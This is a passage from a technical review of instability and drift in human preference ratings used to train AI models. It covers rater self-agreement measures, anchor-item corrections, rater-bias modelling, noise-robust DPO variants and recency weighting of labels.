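Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably include rater IDs. Records of what a rater saw earlier, how long they had worked and which tasks they had done are usually missing. An audit can approximate some of this missing information. The share of recent prompts about violence or self-harm is a rough measure of exposure to distressing material, and gaps between timestamps suggest when people took breaks. To study time-of-day effects, the analyst also needs each rater's time zone.

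The idea that strain is affecting the raters would be less plausible if the labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for the topic, the chatbot version and the instructions. Drift that remained after those adjustments would support the idea but not prove it, since the news or a change of staff could also cause drift.

Repeated items sometimes occur naturally. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents in which stock phrases recur. One person labeled the grammar over several rounds and saw some of the same phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. This gave 286 pairs of decisions. A word's part of speech changed in two pairs, its type of grammatical relation in one, and the word it attached to in none.

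These results are an upper bound on consistency, as the paper acknowledges, because exact repeats of stock phrases are the easiest to annotate consistently. The annotator was also correcting a computer's analysis, so identical phrases may have come with identical suggestions. Natural repeats in chatbot data have a similar problem because many, as in PRISM, are greetings and other generic exchanges.

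### Scoring individual raters

Researchers who evaluate machine translation check self-agreement more often than most, and they wrote more than half of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found. Measuring self-agreement across a group of raters takes fairly few repeats, but measuring it for one person takes many more. For a rater who agrees with their earlier labels 74% of the time, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 20 repeats and about 6 with 200.

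In that team's retest, individual crowdworkers agreed with their own earlier ratings between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so it probably accounts for roughly half of the variance between raters. Removing the least consistent people would not have helped much.

Choices can be checked more cheaply, in a single session. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes having raters compare three answers in pairs. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but C to A is inconsistent, even though no question appeared twice. If a rater departs from their usual choice with probability q on each pair independently, the chance of such a loop is q(1 − q), half the chance that they would contradict themselves on a retest of one pair. With q at 14%, about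 12% of the triplets would contain a loop.

The loop check misses a lot of instability. When ties aren't allowed, as is standard in AI training, random choices still avoid a loop 75% of the time, and Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for that format. A rater who would reverse all three choices tomorrow can also pass. The check can flag stable raters too, because if the question is vague, they may judge one pair by safety and another by kindness, which can produce a loop.

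Very high self-agreement could also be a warning. Shvets suggests that suspiciously stable labels may come from raters who let an AI model do the work. In the study of Sumerian myths, the expert was fairly consistent about where to divide the texts but not about how to label them, while three AI models agreed with their own earlier labels with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. But the comparison involves only one person, who waited five weeks to ten months before repeating the task, while the models repeated it almost at once. A rater with firm views could look just as stable, so high self-agreement alone is not enough to accuse anyone of using a model.

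*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes et al., 2025) presents a free tool that automates much of this work. EffiARA assigns some of the same items to different raters and measures each rater's self-agreement on items they labeled twice. It combines this with agreement between raters into a reliability score. The user sets the weight of each part, and agreement with a reliable rater counts for more than agreement with an unreliable one.

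Cook and colleagues report two projects that used this method. In one, weighting the labels with the scores raised a classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.691 to 0.740. In the other, replacing an unreliable rater with a reliable one raised agreement between raters from 0.396 to 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second result is weak evidence of better labels, because replacing the person who disagrees most will usually raise agreement even if that person was right.

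For moral ratings, a score that counts agreement with other raters can penalize someone who consistently holds a minority view. Counting only raters' agreement with their own earlier answers avoids that problem, but neither score detects a shift that all raters share. If all raters become stricter after an attack, they still agree with one another. They also agree with themselves if their repeated items fall within the same month.

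## What timing, repetition and calibration can correct

A developer who finds unstable ratings can change how raters do the next round of work or adjust the ratings already collected. Each remedy corrects some kinds of error but not others, and one of them, a correction for random mistakes, enlarges the effect of a shift that raters share.

### Spreading the work over dates and hours

The simplest protection against a shared shift is to have raters judge every type of item on many dates. If raters are generally stricter one week, for whatever reason, scores then rise for every topic alike.

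Americans' binding values seem to peak in March and September, so two rounds of rating six months apart could both fall at a peak. Averaging four rounds three months apart would cancel out a smooth cycle with one or two peaks a year, whenever the first round took place.

The effects of news events don't cancel out like this, because nothing pushes the ratings the other way later. In the invented example of the post about a religious minority, the harm score fell from 60 to 45 in the month after an attack. Labels from that month alone would give 45, while labels spread evenly over the year would give 58.75. Balanced timing removes most of the drop whether it was an error or a legitimate change, and the developer can't tell which it was from the schedule alone.

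The same approach works for time of day. There is little evidence that the hour changes moral ratings, but randomly assigning shifts within the hours each person can work takes almost no effort.

Spreading labeling over many dates takes longer, and a company that needs labels for a new kind of request can't wait a year for them. For established topics, it can train each model on the latest twelve months of labels, but labels for the new topic will still depend on when raters gave them.

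### Asking again or asking someone else

Occasion noise shrinks when a rater answers the same question several times. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows by how much. If r is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions, the reliability of an average of k answers is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ratings of single sacrificial dilemmas had a retest correlation of 0.66. Averaging ratings from two occasions would raise the reliability to 0.80, from three to 0.85 and from five to 0.91, so the second rating helps much more than the fifth. For choices, a developer can take the most common of three answers. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, the most common answer would differ from that choice only about 5% of the time.

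These figures assume that errors on different occasions are independent. A rater who repeats a remembered answer adds no information, and two answers given in the same bad mood share the error it causes. Question wording that stays the same affects every answer, so the formula counts its influence as part of the rater's view.

Most developers have a fixed budget, so asking one person again means not asking somebody else. For a single dilemma, a correlation of 0.66 means about 0.66 of the variation in ratings comes from stable differences between people and 0.34 from occasion noise. The table shows the error variance that remains after two ratings of one item.

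| Two ratings | Error in the population's average | Error in the first rater's own view |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, asked twice | 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83 | 0.34/2 = 0.17 |
| Two raters, asked once each | (0.66 + 0.34)/2 = 0.50 | 0.66/2 + 0.34/2 = 0.50 |

For estimating a population's average judgment, a rating from a second person is always at least as good as a second rating from the same person, because it reduces the effect of both the first rater's leaning and the noise. With 100 ratings per item, asking 50 people twice gives an error variance 66% higher than asking 100 people once. Having the two raters work on different dates also reduces any shift in judgment they would share by working on the same date.

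Asking the same person again is better than adding a second rater when the developer wants to know what that person thinks, as in a model that predicts one doctor's kidney decisions. A single answer from the doctor has an error variance of 0.34, and averaging it with a stranger's answer raises this to 0.50.

Repetition can also win when new raters are expensive. Suppose that bringing in another person costs c times as much per item as one answer does. Comparing the two options at equal total cost shows that a second answer from everyone is worth buying when:

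c > 2 × stable variance / occasion variance

For the dilemmas, the threshold is about 4. If hiring and training a specialist costs as much as 500 answers, and the specialist judges 1,000 items, c is 0.5, so the developer should hire more people. If the specialist judges just 100 items, c is 5, so repeats are better value.

A few repeats are worthwhile in any case, because the developer can't estimate occasion noise without them. If 90 people judge an item and 10 of them judge it again, the error variance of the average is about 9% higher than if 100 people had each judged it once.

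### Adjusting scores with anchor items

Anchor items can correct a shift as well as reveal it. The simplest correction subtracts the anchors' movement from every new score:

adjusted score = raw score − (anchor average now − anchor average at the reference date)

Suppose the anchors averaged 50 in June and 55 in December. The request about a partner's messages, which got 71 in December, becomes 71 − 5 = 66. If different people rated in the two months, the correction also removes any difference in how strict they are overall. This is useful if the June raters represented the intended population, but harmful if the December raters represent it better.

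When raters choose between two answers, the developer has to adjust the difference between the answers' scores. If raters were evenly split on an anchor pair and 54.5% now prefer the more deferential answer, that difference has shifted by 0.18 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Subtracting 0.18 makes sense only for new pairs in which one answer is more deferential by a similar amount.

The method works when all the judgments shift together. The table shows what happens to four anchors in that case and in two others, with June as the standard.

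| What changed by December | Movement of the four anchors | Correction to every score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters became stricter about everything | +5, +5, +5, +5 | −5 | Correct for every topic |
| An attack lowered the harm scores of posts about immigration | 0, 0, 0, −15 | +3.75 | Immigration still 11.25 too low, other topics 3.75 too high |
| One anchor came to mean something else | 0, 0, 0, +55 | −13.75 | Every other topic 13.75 too low |

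The last row could describe an anchor about standing close to a stranger. Its score might have risen from 5 in 2019 to 60 in April 2020, because the same words now described a danger. Subtracting the anchors' average movement would then make tax fraud look less harmful, although nobody had changed their mind about it.

Using the median movement of the anchors instead of the average would prevent the damage to other topics in both bad cases, since the median is zero. It would not correct the shift in immigration scores. That requires several anchors on immigration, which would also help identify the cause of the shift. If they all moved, views on the topic probably changed, but if only one did, its wording may have taken on a new meaning.

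Anchors for every topic can become expensive. Four anchors in every 50 items take up 8% of the work, and dividing those ratings among many topics leaves few for each. A correction based on few ratings can do more harm than good. With n different raters on each date, the estimated movement has an error variance of about 2/n, in units of the variance of single ratings. Correcting a shift of d standard deviations therefore helps on average only if:

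n > 2/d²

n has to be about 38 for the full seasonal swing in binding values (0.23 standard deviations), and about 420 for the more realistic swing of 0.069 in a verdict. A smaller n is enough if the same people rate the anchors and the new items, because a panel that happens to be strict is strict about both. A mixed-effects model also lowers the risk.

### Removing inconsistent raters

After collection, a developer can discard or down-weight labels from raters who contradict themselves. This reduces occasion noise if those raters really are noisier than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no preference, but say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models. Demographic and personality traits hardly predicted inconsistency in their data, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring and has to pay for ratings that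 it later discards.

Some evidence supports weighting. Cook and colleagues report that scores based only on self-agreement improved their classifier, as did scores based only on agreement with others. The task was ordinary text classification, where an item is more likely to have one right label than in a moral dispute.

Weighting raters by their agreement with others can reduce a minority's influence on the label even when every rater is consistent. Suppose 60 raters always call a request harmful and 40 always call it harmless. If each rater's weight is the share of raters who agree with them, the first group's share of the total weight rises from 60% to 69% (0.36/0.52). If the developer then recalculates agreement using the new weights, that share rises to 77%.

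Using only self-agreement avoids this, but it can still favor some values over others. In PluriHarms, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters would raise the average harm score by about 6.6 points. If that half is mostly people who judge by theme, filtering would change the standard for harm rather than the amount of noise.

A proper retest has a similar problem. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose kidney choices drew on more features gave less stable answers. In their regression, someone who weighed four features equally would be about 16 percentage points less stable than someone who used only one. Some of that link may be circular, since erratic answers can make a simple rule look complicated. But a strict filter for stability could still favor people with simple rules over people who try to take everything into account. In the study of dialogues aimed at teenagers,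 such a filter would have favored psychologists over parents and the teenagers themselves.

Before filtering, a developer should therefore compare the average views of the people who would be kept with those of the people who would be removed. If the averages differ, giving each group its original share of the total weight is safer than dropping people.

### Estimating each rater's bias

A developer can instead keep every rater and estimate how harsh or lenient each one is. If raters give scores, the developer can simply subtract each rater's average, provided that items were assigned at random. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get the worst requests would look harsh, and the adjustment would treat their low scores as bias.

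Ferrara and colleagues developed a version for choices called BA-DPO. The developer names a feature that shouldn't count, such as length, and the method estimates a number t for each rater's bias towards it:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + t(x − y))))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers, x is 1 if A has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the same for B. If both answers have the feature, the bias cancels out. If only one does, a choice that goes against the rater's bias changes the model more than one that follows it. For example, if the rater's bias is 1 and the model scores both answers equally, a choice against the bias gets a weight of 0.73 and a choice that follows it gets 0.27. Ordinary DPO would give both choices a weight of 0.5.

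In the dataset with signed answers, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. In MultiPref, which used real raters, it removed about half of the increase in length. Neither correction lowered the judged quality of the answers. But the developer has to name every relevant feature. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of the two features in the signatures, the model kept its bias towards the other and part of its bias towards the first.

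The developer can't measure the size of a shared bias from the votes, so they have to choose the feature's rate some other way, for example by keeping the starting model's rate or setting a target such as half. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that can't be derived from the labels.

The t in the formula doesn't have to belong to a person, so a developer could estimate one bias for each month instead. If raters in March and June judged some of the same pairs, the developer could tell from the data how far the two months differed, but not which month was unbiased. Anchor items and balanced timing have the same limit.

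### Training methods that tolerate random errors

Other methods leave the labels alone and change what the model learns from them. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assume that every label has the same known chance e of being reversed. Their method, rDPO, replaces the usual penalty for a choice with:

[(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

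In the first section's example, the penalty was 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. Suppose the true choice is A and 20% of labels are reversed (e = 20%). The corrected penalty is about 0.10 for a correct label and 1.44 for a reversed one. The average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44, or about 0.37, the same as if every label were correct.

The correction still requires extra labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate has the same form as the earlier one for close pairs. When e is 20%, rDPO therefore needs about 2.8 times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, and when e is 40%, it needs 25 times as many.

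The researchers tested rDPO by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. Its reviews scored 0.99 on average after rDPO and 0.88 after ordinary DPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99. The researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, so this task was easier than most moral comparisons. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the real error rate was unknown, they tried several values and got the best results by assuming an error rate of 10%. A larger model's win rate then improved by 51% over the starting model with rDPO, and by 46% with DPO.

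A single error rate fits moral judgments badly, because people waver far more on close cases. For the second kidney study, a developer might set e at 7%, roughly halfway between the rates for easy and controversial pairs. If 99% of raters chose one patient in an easy pair, the corrected share would be 107% (0.5 + 0.49/0.86). A probability can't exceed 100%, so training would keep widening the gap between the two patients' scores.

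The correction also enlarges shifts that raters share. Suppose raters are evenly divided over the year, but 54.5% favor one answer in the month when the developer collects the labels. Correcting for a 14% error rate raises that share to 56.25%. The correction is designed to undo mistakes that pull the share towards one half, so it moves the share away from one half whatever caused the imbalance.

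Later methods let the error rate differ from one comparison to another. *When Human Preferences Flip* tests one such method by reversing 40% of the labels in a public dataset according to features of the answers. The model trained with this method predicted the original choices 71% of the time, compared with 52% for DPO and 48% for rDPO. The test favored the method because the errors came from the same kind of formula that the method uses, although the method used only the answers' lengths as input.

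In the language-model test described earlier, Luo and colleagues gave rDPO the true error rate. Its win rate against DPO trained on clean labels still fell from 49% when 10% of labels were reversed to 40% when 30% were. Their own method held up even though it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels. It also flagged 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at most half of its flags were right. Some of the correct labels that such a method discounts could come from people with unusual but settled views.

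Luo and colleagues also prove that one label often can't reveal an error. Suppose a developer knows the true difference d between two answers' scores, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even the best possible guess about whether it is reversed will be wrong with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

This is 5% when d is 3, 31% when d is 0.8 and 46% when d is 0.18. So in the close cases, where people waver most, guessing from one label is hardly better than tossing a coin, and finding those errors requires a second answer.

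Researchers continue to refine these methods. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a variant that is less cautious about uncertain labels than earlier ones and reports better results with noisy preferences. *PORT* (2026) points out that some methods may discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens (words or parts of words) are faulty. Neither refinement addresses cases where most labels shift together.

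### Giving recent labels more weight

If people's views have changed for good, old labels will teach a model outdated standards. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced a form of DPO that gives each label a weight of:

weight = g^(number of periods since the label)

where g is between 0 and 1. With g at 0.95, a label loses half of its weight in about 14 periods. The method needs a date for every label and enough labels from each period. It also treats present preferences as the ones to follow, and its theoretical guarantee assumes a known limit on how much preferences can change in total.

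In one test, Son and colleagues made preferences drift gradually from survey answers given in the United States to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Simply adding the date to each prompt made little difference. When preferences changed suddenly near the end of the data, the method's advantage reached 20 percentage points in some cases. When preferences didn't change, it was no less accurate than ordinary DPO.

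All of this drift was artificial and went in one direction. In one dataset, the researchers also used the date of the sudden change to set g, and a developer may not know that date.

A seasonal cycle is different because the old views come back. Suppose 54.5% of raters prefer an answer in March and September, and 45.5% do in June and December. Averaging the four quarters equally gives 50%. If each quarter instead gets half the weight of the one after it, a model trained at the end of March learns 51.5%. By June, that model is 6 points away from current opinion, while an equally weighted one is 4.5 points away. A model trained in June learns 48.5%, so the two recency-weighted models differ by 3 points only because they were trained in different seasons.

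Giving recent judgments more weight also exaggerates short reactions to the news. In the example of the post about a religious minority, weighting all twelve months equally gave a score of 58.75. Reducing the weight by 20% for each month of age lowers the score to 56.8 if the attack happened in the latest month.

A developer who expects both lasting drift and a seasonal cycle can discount older labels by year instead of by month. For example, labels from the past twelve months could all get full weight, and those from the year before could get half. The model will follow lasting changes more slowly, but the weighting won't favor any season.

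### Asking for reasons and a second judgment

The statistical methods can't show why a rater changed an answer. The most direct way to find out is the review suggested earlier, in which raters look at their conflicting answers on another day. The developer shouldn't tell raters which answer came first, and should let them reply that neither is right or that they have no settled view.

The reason then affects which answer to keep. An answer based on new information, as in the bleach case, should stand, and one based on a misreading can be discarded. If the rater can't give a reason, averaging the answers is safer. This can correct misreadings and some occasion noise without penalizing raters who consistently hold a minority view.

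The extra work is modest if the developer repeats only some of the items. If a developer collects 10,000 ratings, repeats 1,000 of them and finds conflicts in 20% of the repeats, raters would have 200 conflicts to review. The repeats and reviews would add 12% to the number of judgments, although each review takes longer than an ordinary rating.

A reflective answer may be no better than another quick one. To check, the developer can ask raters to reflect on half of the conflicts and simply rate the other half a third time, then ask everyone again a few weeks later. If reflection helps people find a settled view, their reflective answers should predict the last round better than the quick third ratings do.

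Reflection won't remove an influence that is still present, such as the wording, so raters should see both wordings when they review a conflict. If a conflict arises in the month after an attack, raters who review it a week later may still be reacting to the same news, so a second review some months later would be a better test.
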